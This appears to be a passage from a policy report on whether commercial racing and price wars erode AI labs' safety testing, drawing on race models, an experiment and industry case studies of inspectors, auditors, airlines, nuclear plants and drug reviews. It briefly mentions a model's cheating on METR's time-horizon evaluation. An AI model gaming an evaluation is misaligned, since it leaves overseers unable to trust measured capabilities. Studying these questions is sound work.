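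Better safety work also achieves less in a race than it would without one. In Gan's model, when every lab must spend 25% of its compute on safety, the labs respond by raising research to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. With the same safety spending under a common rule, the chance would be 4%. Gan concludes that the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but no speed limit, would not slow the race.

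### What rivals can see

Fudenberg and Koh find that two profit-seeking firms can sometimes hold back without a rule requiring it. In their model, each firm continuously chooses how fast to advance its technology, while a safety threshold rises steadily. A disaster would end both firms' profits, but it can happen only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold. Each firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does.

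The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. In one of the paper's examples, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 2, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 1, and safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If racing carries a constant hazard rate below 0.5, the firms can't keep to the safe pace. Above 1, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, since a leader gains by pausing even if its rival never does. Between 0.5 and 1, either racing or the safe pace can last. Both firms would be better off holding back in that range, but each does so only if it expects the other to.

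Secrecy makes holding back harder in that middle range. Labs use new models internally before they release them, so rivals see each other's progress late. If the delay is six months and a firm holding back for safety advances at half speed, a firm that secretly works at full speed builds a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead afterwards. Restraint in the middle range therefore survives only if the delay is short enough. If the hazard is low, restraint fails however short the delay is, and if the hazard is high enough, restraint can survive any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator based inside the lab, such as METR, could shorten the delay by tracking internal progress.

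*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), their earlier paper, complicates that advice. In its model, a firm that stops developing can't start again, and its rival learns of the stop only after a delay. If the delay is too long, neither firm may ever stop, and disaster is then certain. But a shorter delay gives each firm a reason to wait until it has confirmed that the other has stopped. If the firms trust each other moderately, a small improvement in detection can make waiting so attractive that neither stops first, and only a larger improvement gets them to stop early again.

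A thorough review delays a release slightly, and rivals find it as hard as other outsiders do to tell how thorough it was. If the race models are right, labs will find it easier to match each other on publishing reports than on the length and difficulty of the tests behind them.

### When competition pays for safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a more hopeful result by looking at the companies that buy AI models. One provider sells a model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use it as a chatbot, which might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking and so cost the agency money. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies can pay for further safety training of their own before they compete for customers.

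Competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from the others. By Tsoy's formulas, if five firms sell products halfway between unrelated and identical, a firm that lowers its accident costs gains about 2.3 times as much as the industry as a whole, with the difference coming out of its rivals' profits.

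That result compares competing firms with a coordinated industry, so it doesn't mean that more competition always leads to more safety. Stronger competition also reduces the firms' profits, and with them what the firms gain from each improvement. Adding firms reduces what each would invest without the provider's help. Making their products more alike reduces that investment at first, and increases it only once the products are close substitutes.

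The provider, whose position is closest to a frontier lab's, may spend too little on safety. Its safety work helps every agency, but it recovers only part of that benefit through its fees. The agencies would together pay more for a safer model, but each negotiates alone and has no reason to pay for the others. The provider also spends less on safety when it charges by the token, as labs do for most of their business customers, than when it sells subscriptions.

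Tsoy's main model has a single provider, so it can't show what happens when labs undercut each other. It also assumes that accidents don't harm the provider's own reputation. The result applies to errors that customers notice and suffer from, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice. The model excludes catastrophic risks, so it gives no reason to expect the market to fund tests for biological weapons or loss of control.

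### An experiment with an artificial race

All of these models assume that firms calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They paired participants recruited online, asked each to play a company developing a technology, and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

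In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If one player chose Safe and the other Unsafe, the Safe player earned 0.6 and the Unsafe player 2.4. The game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

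Only the winner could lose everything for having played Unsafe. The probability of this was the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In a nine-round game, a single Unsafe move was enough to win outright against someone who always played Safe, and it carried only a 10% risk even when the maximum was 90%.

The data supported neither of the main hypotheses the researchers had registered in advance. They expected people facing the 90% maximum to play Safe more often than those facing 60%, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. They also expected a player's general appetite for risk, measured with a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe moves, but it didn't. The group with the 10% maximum, which they added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time, so a large enough difference in risk seemed to matter.

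The result most relevant to AI labs is that players tended to copy a rival's Unsafe move, though this comes from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned. For a player who had just played Safe, the odds of playing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe (coefficient 0.607). A player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time. The size of the effect is uncertain. The preregistered statistical model, which allows each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, gives odds only 1.3 times as high, and that result falls just short of the usual standard of significance.

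The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker than the evidence for copying. After a round in which both had played Safe, a player who was further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result only just reached statistical significance and disappeared in an analysis that excluded players' first moves. The estimated effect of falling behind changed direction after a player's own Unsafe move.

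A game like this can show that a race with certain rules is enough to make ordinary people choose recklessly, even if they have no special taste for risk. But everyone had a rival, so there was no comparison group to show whether competition caused those choices. The researchers also didn't assign the rival's moves at random, so the copying is an association that earlier play in each game might partly explain.

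Companies differ from the players in ways that could make them either more or less likely to skip safety checks. Employees who object, customers who leave or a board that overrules the chief executive might restrain a lab. But a lab also competes for far more than £2, and much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on others, whereas an Unsafe move in the game put only the player's own winnings at risk. Perhaps most importantly, the players saw each other's choices after every round. Labs can see and copy a rival's missing system card or loosened policy, but they can't easily copy a shortened test they don't know about.

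### What each account predicts

The models make different predictions about what outsiders should see as the price war continues.

| Account | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation condition | When a lab's profits fall, it first cuts expensive checks that outsiders can't see | A lab under long financial strain keeps those checks |
| Gan | Labs shift compute to research when a strong rival enters, and one lab's restraint slows the others only partly | Rivals fully match one lab's slowdown without a common rule |
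| Fudenberg and Koh | At moderate risk, mutual restraint lasts longer when labs can quickly see each other's internal progress | Restraint lasts just as long between labs that hide their progress |
| Tsoy | Companies that use AI pay to prevent errors that cost them sales, while labs spend less than those companies would jointly fund | Labs spend as much on shared safety work as their customers would jointly want |
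| Fernández Domingos and Han | A lab is more likely to cut a visible corner soon after a rival does | Lapses are no more common after a rival's lapse than at other times |

The evidence so far does little to distinguish copying from the reputation condition. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and xAI all published safety reports late, as copying would predict, but a pressure that affected all three would produce the same pattern. Published testing windows mostly did not shrink during the price cuts of 2026. This is only weak evidence against the reputation condition, because it predicts that labs will cut hidden work first. The timing of future lapses would be more informative. If a lab skips a report just after a rival does, while its own profits are steady, copying is the more likely explanation. If a lab skips one just after its profits collapse, and no rival has lapsed, the reputation condition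 fits better.

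## Inspectors, auditors and rating agencies that compete for clients

Concern for reputation keeps a firm's standards high only if its customers want high standards, but an inspection firm's customers often want lenient ones. A driver with a dirty engine wants a pass certificate, and a factory wants a report that puts its pollution below the legal limit. If they choose and pay the inspector, the inspector can win business by being lenient. The people who rely on the verdict, such as those who breathe the air nearby, have no say in choosing the inspector.

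Competition doesn't have this effect on firms in general. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) summarises a study in which firms under competitive pressure tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries. But unlike most firms, inspectors, auditors and rating agencies judge the customers who pay them. Labs choose which outsiders test their models, so a price war could make labs more careful about faults their customers notice and still give outside evaluators a reason to go easy on the labs.

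### Emissions tests in New York

Licensed private stations test car emissions in New York State. Between 2007 and 2010 the state fixed the fee at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations couldn't compete on price. Most also repaired cars, which was worth far more than testing. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners were 11% less likely to return the next year if a station had failed their car. The paper cites repair and service costs of over $2,200 a year for a 2006 Jeep, with gross margins of around 50%. If a returning owner brought in all of that work, failing the car would cost the station $50 to $120 in expected future profit, depending on whether the 11% is relative or in percentage points. Failing a car can also bring in repair work, but the owner can go elsewhere for the retest.

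The study covers 28 million tests at 11,423 stations. For each station, the researchers counted the rivals within 0.2 miles, an average of 1.6, and compared results for cars of the same make and model, adjusting for age, mileage and area. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by 0.089 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so a station with one more rival passed about one in 80 of the cars it would otherwise have failed. The first rival appeared to have about three times the effect of the average one. The researchers estimate that competition produced at least 39,000 extra passes in four years.

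Drivers in crowded areas might simply look after their cars better. The differences between groups make that explanation less likely.

| Group | Change in pass rate for each extra rival, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All stations | +0.09 |
| Cars built 1996–2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars built from 2001 | About 0 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | About 0 |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations in their first year | +0.29 |
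| Fleet stations, closed to the public | −0.82 |

Mechanics can cheat by erasing a car's stored fault codes just before the test. This also resets several self-checks, which finish only after the car has been driven for a while. The rules allowed older cars to pass with two unfinished self-checks and newer cars with only one, so the trick worked more often on older cars. Competition raised pass rates only for older cars. It had no clear effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

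New stations responded most strongly to rivals but started stricter. With no rival nearby, a new station's pass rate was almost one point lower than an established station's. By these estimates, a new station became more lenient than an established one only when it had at least five rivals.

Universities, utilities and city governments run fleet stations for their own vehicles, so they have no customers to lose and their pass rates shouldn't depend on how many competitors are nearby. Their lower pass rates in crowded areas suggest that these areas differ in some way the researchers couldn't measure. If the same difference affects public stations, the true effect of competition is larger than 0.09. Bennett and colleagues accept that they can't prove cause and effect, because stations choose where to open.

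A regulator would struggle to catch any single lenient pass, because a car with freshly erased codes can have much the same test record as a healthy one. In 2010 New York carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, but the extra leniency near rivals persisted. The study compares places, not years, so it can't show how quickly a strict station turns lenient after a rival opens.

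A later study, Habte and Holm's *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient* (2022), analysed 22.5 million Swedish roadworthiness tests from 2010 to 2015 and also found more leniency where there was more competition. The Swedish parliament had expected standards of road safety and environmental control to stay high when it opened vehicle inspection to competition, according to the Swedish National Audit Office's *Re-regulation of the vehicle inspection market* (2021). The new market was heavily regulated and designed to reduce the temptation to break the rules. The effect therefore isn't limited to places with New York's fixed fees or to the tricks its mechanics used.

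### Credit ratings as Fitch grew

Companies that issue bonds pay rating agencies to judge the risk that a company will default, and investors read the ratings for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated this business, but Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) could test whether the two older agencies changed their ratings more where Fitch took more of the market.

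Ratings rose, as issuers wanted, when Fitch gained market share. A rise of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share went with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five, or one in nine with stricter statistical controls. The effect was larger for companies with more debt, which gain more from a good rating.

The ratings also became less informative. Companies that the agencies rated as risky were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those they rated as safe when Fitch's share was low (13%), but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high (31%). These ratios come from the simplest version of the analysis and rest on fewer than 200 defaults, but ratings also lost almost two thirds of their power to predict default in a version that controlled for company accounts, year and industry.

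The mechanism here differs from New York's. Moody's and S&P rated nearly every taxable corporate bond sold in the United States, whether or not the issuer paid, so a company couldn't escape a bad rating by taking its business to Fitch. Becker and Milbourn think the more likely explanation is that competition from Fitch reduced the future profits the older agencies could expect from a good reputation, so they had less reason to protect it. This is Klein and Leffler's argument applied to the checker, and it holds even if no client threatens to leave.

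Leniency was also hard to detect. Agencies may rate a bond ten or twenty years before it matures, and few companies default in any one year, so investors needed many years of data to see that ratings had lost accuracy. The change was also gradual, happening over roughly a decade as Fitch grew.

Other researchers dispute the result. Fitch may have grown fastest in industries where ratings were about to rise for some other reason. Becker and Milbourn tested several such explanations and found, for example, that Fitch's share didn't follow an industry's profits or its demand for credit. But Bae, Kang and Wang, in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015), found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they controlled for unobserved differences between industries.

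Evidence on government debt is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller and relatively lenient agency, gained share. An established checker may therefore respond to a lenient rival by becoming stricter, perhaps to stand out. The paper also found that pressure from regulators reduced rating inflation. Because their results are mixed, the credit-rating studies are weaker evidence for a race to the bottom than the vehicle-testing studies, which found the same result in two countries.

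### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, because researchers there randomly varied auditors' incentives. The state requires the most polluting factories to commission a yearly audit, in which a private firm measures their air and water pollution on three visits. Factories chose and paid the auditors. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely used them, even though no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

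Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with 473 factories. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid every auditor the same fee from a central fund.
- They had engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the measurements, unannounced.
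- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose figures had matched the repeat measurements.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took measurements at factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for soot and other airborne particles, but the true figure was 59%. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a factory within the limit, usually just below it. Many auditors probably never took samples, since J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* puts the average fee at 24,000 rupees and the cost of a proper audit at 40,000.

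The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories under the new system, so the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors. The difference was visible from the first round of visits. Some distortion remained. Auditors under the new system still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while repeat measurements put only 14% there.

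The factories then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the fall came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues link this pattern to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for extreme cases. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of these factories, so an honest report of high pollution could lead to a severe penalty.

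The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests that the payments helped. But the researchers introduced them for all the reformed factories at once, with no separate comparison group. J-PAL thinks it reasonable to expect similar results in other audit markets, while Duflo and colleagues say the findings may not apply to other sectors.

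### When checks stayed strict, and how AI evaluators compare

In New York, competition didn't raise pass rates where the owner was unlikely to switch or had no outside station to choose. In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly when factories could no longer pick them. AI evaluators have no such protection, because a lab can normally decide whom to invite and need not invite the same group again. Duflo and colleagues point out that if the only change had been to pay auditors from a central fund, factories could still have shopped for a friendly one. Similarly, an evaluator that takes no money from a lab still depends on it if the lab controls its access. Without that access, the evaluator can't publish anything about an unreleased model, and its funders and staff may judge it by what it publishes.

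Labs make the release decision themselves, so a lenient evaluator would have no pass certificate to falsify. It would more likely accept too few days for testing, leave out an awkward test or soften a conclusion. There is some evidence that evaluators resist this. Apollo Research refused to assess Claude Opus 4.6 formally, and METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic over a threshold, even though both groups depended on Anthropic for access. But this evidence is limited to public cases, and outsiders couldn't tell if an evaluator had quietly toned down a report. The main test will be whether labs keep inviting evaluators who have criticised them.

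More evaluators could make this better or worse. If a lab invites only one group and can replace it, each new group makes it easier to drop a strict one, just as a second inspection station nearby makes it easier for a driver to avoid a strict one. But groups can expose each other's omissions if the lab invites several at once and all of them publish. A price war makes replacement more tempting because a lab in a hurry has more reason to choose an evaluator that finishes in four days and asks for little. Some labs have since signed agreements with outside assessors, which limit this risk to the extent that they make an evaluator hard to remove.

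The test's design mattered too. Competition had no measurable effect on newer cars in New York, where the rules left mechanics less room to manipulate the result. AI evaluations leave evaluators a good deal of room to do so. For example, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR published every version, but a group anxious to keep its access could have reported only the lowest one without saying anything false. Evaluators can reduce that freedom by publishing their scoring rules before they see the model.

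Reputation also works as a safeguard only if errors are discovered. Becker and Milbourn contrast rating agencies with stock analysts, whose forecasts improve with competition, according to other research. Investors pay indirectly for the analysts' work and learn within months whether a forecast was right. If AI evaluators miss an easy way to break a model's safeguards, users may find it within days of the launch. But if they wrongly conclude that a model can't help someone make a pathogen, people may find out only after a disaster, or never. Reputation is therefore weakest as a safeguard in tests for the most dangerous capabilities.

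Gujarat's repeat measurements dealt with this by checking the auditors directly, without waiting for harm. AI has no routine equivalent, though the British and American government institutes have both tested some of the same models. If they ran some identical tests without seeing each other's results, each would be a check on the other. This would take more testing time, which a lab under pressure to launch has good reason to refuse.

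The fleet stations in New York suggest that internal inspectors can be stricter than outside ones. They tested their own employers' vehicles, yet with no rivals nearby their pass rates were about four points lower than those of public stations for similar cars. But an AI lab's internal testers face pressure that the fleet mechanics did not, because failing a flagship model delays its launch, whereas a city loses little by failing a van that its mechanics can repair and test again.

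## Safety under cost and time pressure in other industries

Labs do most of their testing themselves, so their closest counterparts in other industries are often producers under cost and time pressure rather than hired inspectors. An airline that inspects its own engines, for example, has no client to please, but the inspection costs money and keeps an aircraft on the ground. The airline therefore has much the same reasons to cut an inspection short as a lab has to cut short a safety test.

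### Airline profits and accidents

*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accident records of 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins, the share of revenue left as profit before interest and tax. Rose matched each year's accidents with the previous year's margin, because a crash also hurts profits in the year it happens. The analysis controlled for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and anything that affected all airlines in the same year.

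A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents (3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42), though this estimate is significant only at the 10% level. The link was stronger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so it probably doesn't just reflect some airlines having managers who are good at both profits and safety.

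The link was strongest among the smaller airlines in the sample, where a ten-point fall in margin went with roughly 23–32% more accidents. Large airlines showed no clear effect. Accidents are too rare to establish that the groups differ. The evidence for a difference is stronger for incidents (hazards that end without serious injury or damage), but airlines may not report these consistently.

Rose suggests that large airlines may have less trouble paying for safety, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) may supervise them more tightly. The first explanation would make the result fairly reassuring about OpenAI and Anthropic, which can raise billions of dollars. The second would make it less reassuring, since no regulator watches the labs' tests as closely as the FAA watches airlines.

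In 1978 the US government started to let airlines set their own fares and choose their own routes. Accident rates kept falling, and Rose found no increase in risk after 1978. McKenzie's *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate* quotes a contrary claim, made in 1990 by the attorney Paul Stephen Dempsey, that the price competition resulting from deregulation had "a deleterious effect upon carrier safety".

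Both of Rose's results can be true. By the main estimate, a ten-percentage-point fall in every airline's margin would have raised accidents by only about 10%, and better aircraft could have hidden an increase of that size. The reform also left the FAA's safety rules in force.

A later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 found that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. An accident was 7% less likely for each 10% by which an airline missed or beat its profit goal. Managers close to a target may trim safety spending to reach it, perhaps without consciously deciding to. If labs behave the same way, a lab slightly short of its revenue goal may be more likely to rush a review than one that has missed it badly.

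### Nuclear plants in competitive markets

Starting in the late 1990s, American utilities sold 48 of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to independent companies. The utilities had charged regulated prices that covered their costs, while the new owners had to sell electricity at market prices. Some policymakers feared the buyers would neglect safety, and the US nuclear regulator commissioned Bier, Joosten and colleagues to identify the possible consequences.

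Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used the unsold reactors as a comparison group, subtracting the change at unsold reactors from the change at sold ones. For example, if malfunctions fell from four a year to two at sold reactors and from four to three at unsold ones, the estimated effect of the sale would be a reduction of one malfunction a year.

Sold plants had fewer malfunctions that forced an unplanned change in power, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare. The improvement is more striking because the sold plants also ran more. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, whom Hausman cites, found that generation rose by 10 percentage points after the sales.

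Hausman's explanation is that the new owners lost more money when a plant stopped than a utility with guaranteed cost recovery did. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $30 per megawatt-hour above its running costs, for example, each day of shutdown costs the owner $720,000, enough to pay for a good deal of maintenance.

The improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered problems in the data and methods, and found a much smaller effect on unplanned emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to the criticisms. The dispute is about whether safety improved, so the finding that it did not get worse is more secure.

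That finding applies to routine events, since nobody can measure the risk of a meltdown directly. Hausman also thinks the result depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant, and may not hold for a plant near the end of its life. AI labs rarely face anything like a forced shutdown. If users find a weakness in a model's safeguards, the lab can usually keep selling the model while fixing it, so a missed problem costs the lab less than it would cost a plant owner.

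### Drug reviews against a deadline

A lab with a fixed launch date may run out of time for testing even if it has plenty of money. The best evidence on this problem concerns the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. A 1992 law let the agency collect fees from drug companies in return for faster decisions. The FDA had six months to decide on a drug that promised a significant medical advance, and 12 months for a standard drug, reduced to ten after 1997. It had to meet these deadlines in 90% of cases or risk losing fees that paid its staff.

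*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) showed that approvals then bunched just before the deadline. For drugs with a six-month limit, the monthly chance of approval was about eight times as high in month six as in month four. By month eight it had fallen to just over a twelfth of its month-six level. No such peak appeared before the deadlines existed.

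Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) originally found that 14% of drugs approved near a deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. A severe problem meant that the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. The FDA pointed out errors, and Carpenter admitted to omitting four or five warnings. The corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs and 5% of 226, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. The correction lowered the ratio from nearly five to three, and the new ratio is based on only about 13 drugs with severe problems in the first group and 11 in the second.

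The 2012 paper followed 337 drugs. After adjusting for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, it found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli cleaned the data, added factors they thought the paper had wrongly left out, and found no robust or statistically significant relationship. Nardinelli had defended the FDA's position in 2008 as one of its economists, which is a reason to check the critique carefully but doesn't make it wrong.

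A different research team found a smaller effect. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) covered 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 and reported 1.9 times as many safety events among those approved near the deadline, with a confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.05. The two samples overlap, so this isn't a fully independent test.

The result could also arise because doubtful drugs take longer to review and so end up close to the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by comparing near-deadline approvals with drugs approved after a similar time before the deadlines existed, and the result held. Their data on advisory committees suggest that the deadlines shortened the last stage of review, when staff discuss the evidence and decide how to warn doctors and patients.

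In the 2017 study, drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the rest, probably because many were easy cases. In nuclear licensing, by contrast, *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that reactors with longer operating-licence reviews went on to have fewer reportable safety events, even with many statistical controls. Reviews also tended to be longer when state governments were more involved, so some of the extra time may have reflected extra scrutiny. The length of an AI review is therefore weak evidence of its quality by itself. An evaluator's report that the launch date forced them to stop before finishing would be much stronger evidence.

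### NASA and the 737 MAX

Two well-known engineering programmes show how managers can let safety work shrink to meet a deadline or stay within budget. Neither case has a proper comparison group.

NASA's administrator, Daniel Goldin, introduced "faster, better, cheaper" in 1992 to replace a few expensive spacecraft with many small ones. The historian Howard McCurdy counted 16 such missions up to 1999, six of which (38%) failed. Government Executive's *Faster and Cheaper, but Not Better* (2000) reports that Goldin told the Senate that all but ten of the 146 payloads NASA had launched in eight years had succeeded, a failure rate of 7%. His count covers far more than the missions people usually associate with the slogan.

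The failures that ended the programme came in late 1999. NASA lost one Mars spacecraft because a contractor had not converted data to metric units, and another probably because of a fault in its braking system. The Los Angeles Times' *NASA, We Have a Problem* reports that staff had been working 80-hour weeks and had cut back testing. An independent team found that managers had fixed the schedule, cost, scientific goals and launch rocket, with too little margin in any of them. *Failure Analysis*, in Dr. Dobb's, summarises the finding by saying that risk was the only remaining variable. Goldin admitted that he had "pushed too hard".

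Even so, a 38% failure rate could be worth accepting. If a large mission costs $1 billion and succeeds 95% of the time, while small ones cost $100 million each and succeed 62% of the time, $1 billion buys about six successful small missions or one large one. Dillon and Madsen (2015) ask in *Faster-Better-Cheaper Projects* whether NASA took too much risk or overreacted to the two Mars losses. An AI lab can't apply the same arithmetic so easily, because a lost probe mainly harms its owner, while a dangerous model could harm people who had no part in the decision to release it.

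Boeing developed the 737 MAX under pressure from Airbus, which in December 2010 launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling jet with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering a new aircraft, but in August 2011 it committed to putting new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. This was quicker and cheaper, and it let Boeing promise airlines that their 737 pilots would need little retraining.

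The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. An early design could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees, but the final version could move it by 2.5 degrees, repeatedly, based on a single sensor. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and officials who had seen the early design did not fully understand how much more powerful the software had become.

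The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Crashes in October 2018 and March 2019, both involving the plane's MCAS flight-control software and a faulty sensor reading, killed 346 people, and the FAA grounded the plane for 20 months. The law required a safety review, so the review continued, but it became less thorough, which could also happen at AI labs. The case also shows the danger of treating a new version as a small change to a product that has already passed review.

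Airbus was competing just as hard for the same customers, and its A320neo had no comparable disaster, so rivalry alone doesn't explain the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing's design choices and the FAA's reliance on the company's own staff also mattered.

### A pledge without penalties

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme resembles the labs' voluntary commitments more closely than any aircraft rule does. The American trade association for chemical makers adopted it in 1989, when the industry's reputation was still suffering from the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Members had to sign principles and follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. At first no outsider checked whether they did, and the association did not punish members that fell short.

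*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, between 1987 and 1996, adjusting for plant size and the kind of chemicals made. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and some estimates suggest they improved more slowly. Dirtier companies were also more likely to join. King and Lenox argue that without penalties, a poor performer can benefit from a programme's reputation without doing the work it requires. The industry association later required members to get outside certification.

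The comparison would miss any pressure the programme put on non-members to clean up too. It also can't show how members would have responded to a price war, because King and Lenox compared companies by membership, not by how much competition they faced. Responsible Care had well over a hundred members, most of them unknown to the public, while journalists and researchers read the policies that frontier labs publish. That scrutiny makes it harder for labs to free-ride, at least in ways outsiders can see.

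### Why famous disasters mislead

Estimating how often pressure leads to disaster requires counting the projects that faced the same pressure and ended well. People who worry about competition and safety tend to cite the 737 MAX and the lost Mars probes, and few cite nuclear plants that ran well after a sale. Disasters are easy to remember, and investigators write long reports about them.

Suppose companies run 1,000 projects, 800 of them on tight schedules, and 1% of projects end in disaster whether or not the schedule is tight. Eight disasters then come from rushed projects and two from the others. Someone who studies only those ten will find time pressure in 80% of them and may blame the pressure, although it made no difference. A forecaster needs the 1% disaster rate, and estimating it requires counting the 792 rushed projects that went well.

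Hindsight adds to the problem. After a crash, investigators search old emails for complaints about the schedule, but nobody does this when a project succeeds. Almost any company's emails would contain such complaints.

Famous cases can also make the erosion of standards look rarer than it is. The lenient emissions tests in New York caused no single newsworthy event, and the extent of false pollution readings in Gujarat became known only because researchers repeated the measurements. Looking only at disasters therefore misses places where standards slip without one, and it also exaggerates how often pressure ends in catastrophe.

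Studies with a comparison group avoid much of this bias because they include the uneventful cases. The Gujarat trial deserves the most weight because researchers assigned the reform at random. The airline, nuclear, drug and emissions studies come next. Their results can still be misleading if the groups differ in ways the researchers did not measure, or if journals prefer to publish studies that find an effect. The 737 MAX and NASA cases are most useful for showing how a review can fail, but they provide very little evidence of how often reviews fail.

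### The cases together

The table combines these six cases with the three on paid checkers.

| Case | Source of pressure | Enforcement | Direction of effect | Time taken | Closeness to AI review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York emissions tests | Drivers choose among rival stations | State audits, loss of licence | More lenient near rivals | Not measured | Medium: the client picks the checker |
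| Credit ratings | Fitch's growth | Mainly reputation | Higher and less accurate ratings (disputed) | About a decade | Medium: errors surface late |
| Gujarat pollution audits | Factories choose and pay auditors | Weak before the reform, random rechecks after | False reports before, far fewer after | First visits after the reform | Medium: labs also choose their evaluators |
| US airlines | Low profits, then price competition | Strong safety regulator | More accidents at less profitable airlines, but no rise after deregulation | About a year | Low: failures are public |
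| US nuclear plants | Market prices | Regulator can close a plant | No worse, possibly better | Several years | Low: owners pay for every outage |
| FDA drug reviews | Legal deadlines | Review required by law, fees at risk if late | More problems after last-minute approvals (disputed) | Last two months of a review | Medium: review before release, but by a government |
| NASA missions | Fixed budgets and dates | Internal | Less testing, six of 16 missions failed | Seven years | Medium: managers could cut their own tests |
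| Boeing 737 MAX | A rival's launch | Certification required by law, much of it delegated | Shallow review of new software | Seven years from launch to first crash | High: the developer checks an upgrade in a race |
| Responsible Care | Cost of keeping a pledge | None at first | Members improved no faster than others | Within seven years | High: voluntary promises |

Eight of the nine cases concern whether standards fall under pressure. In seven of the eight, standards were lower under greater pressure, and nuclear power was the exception. The ninth case, Responsible Care, tests whether a pledge works without penalties.

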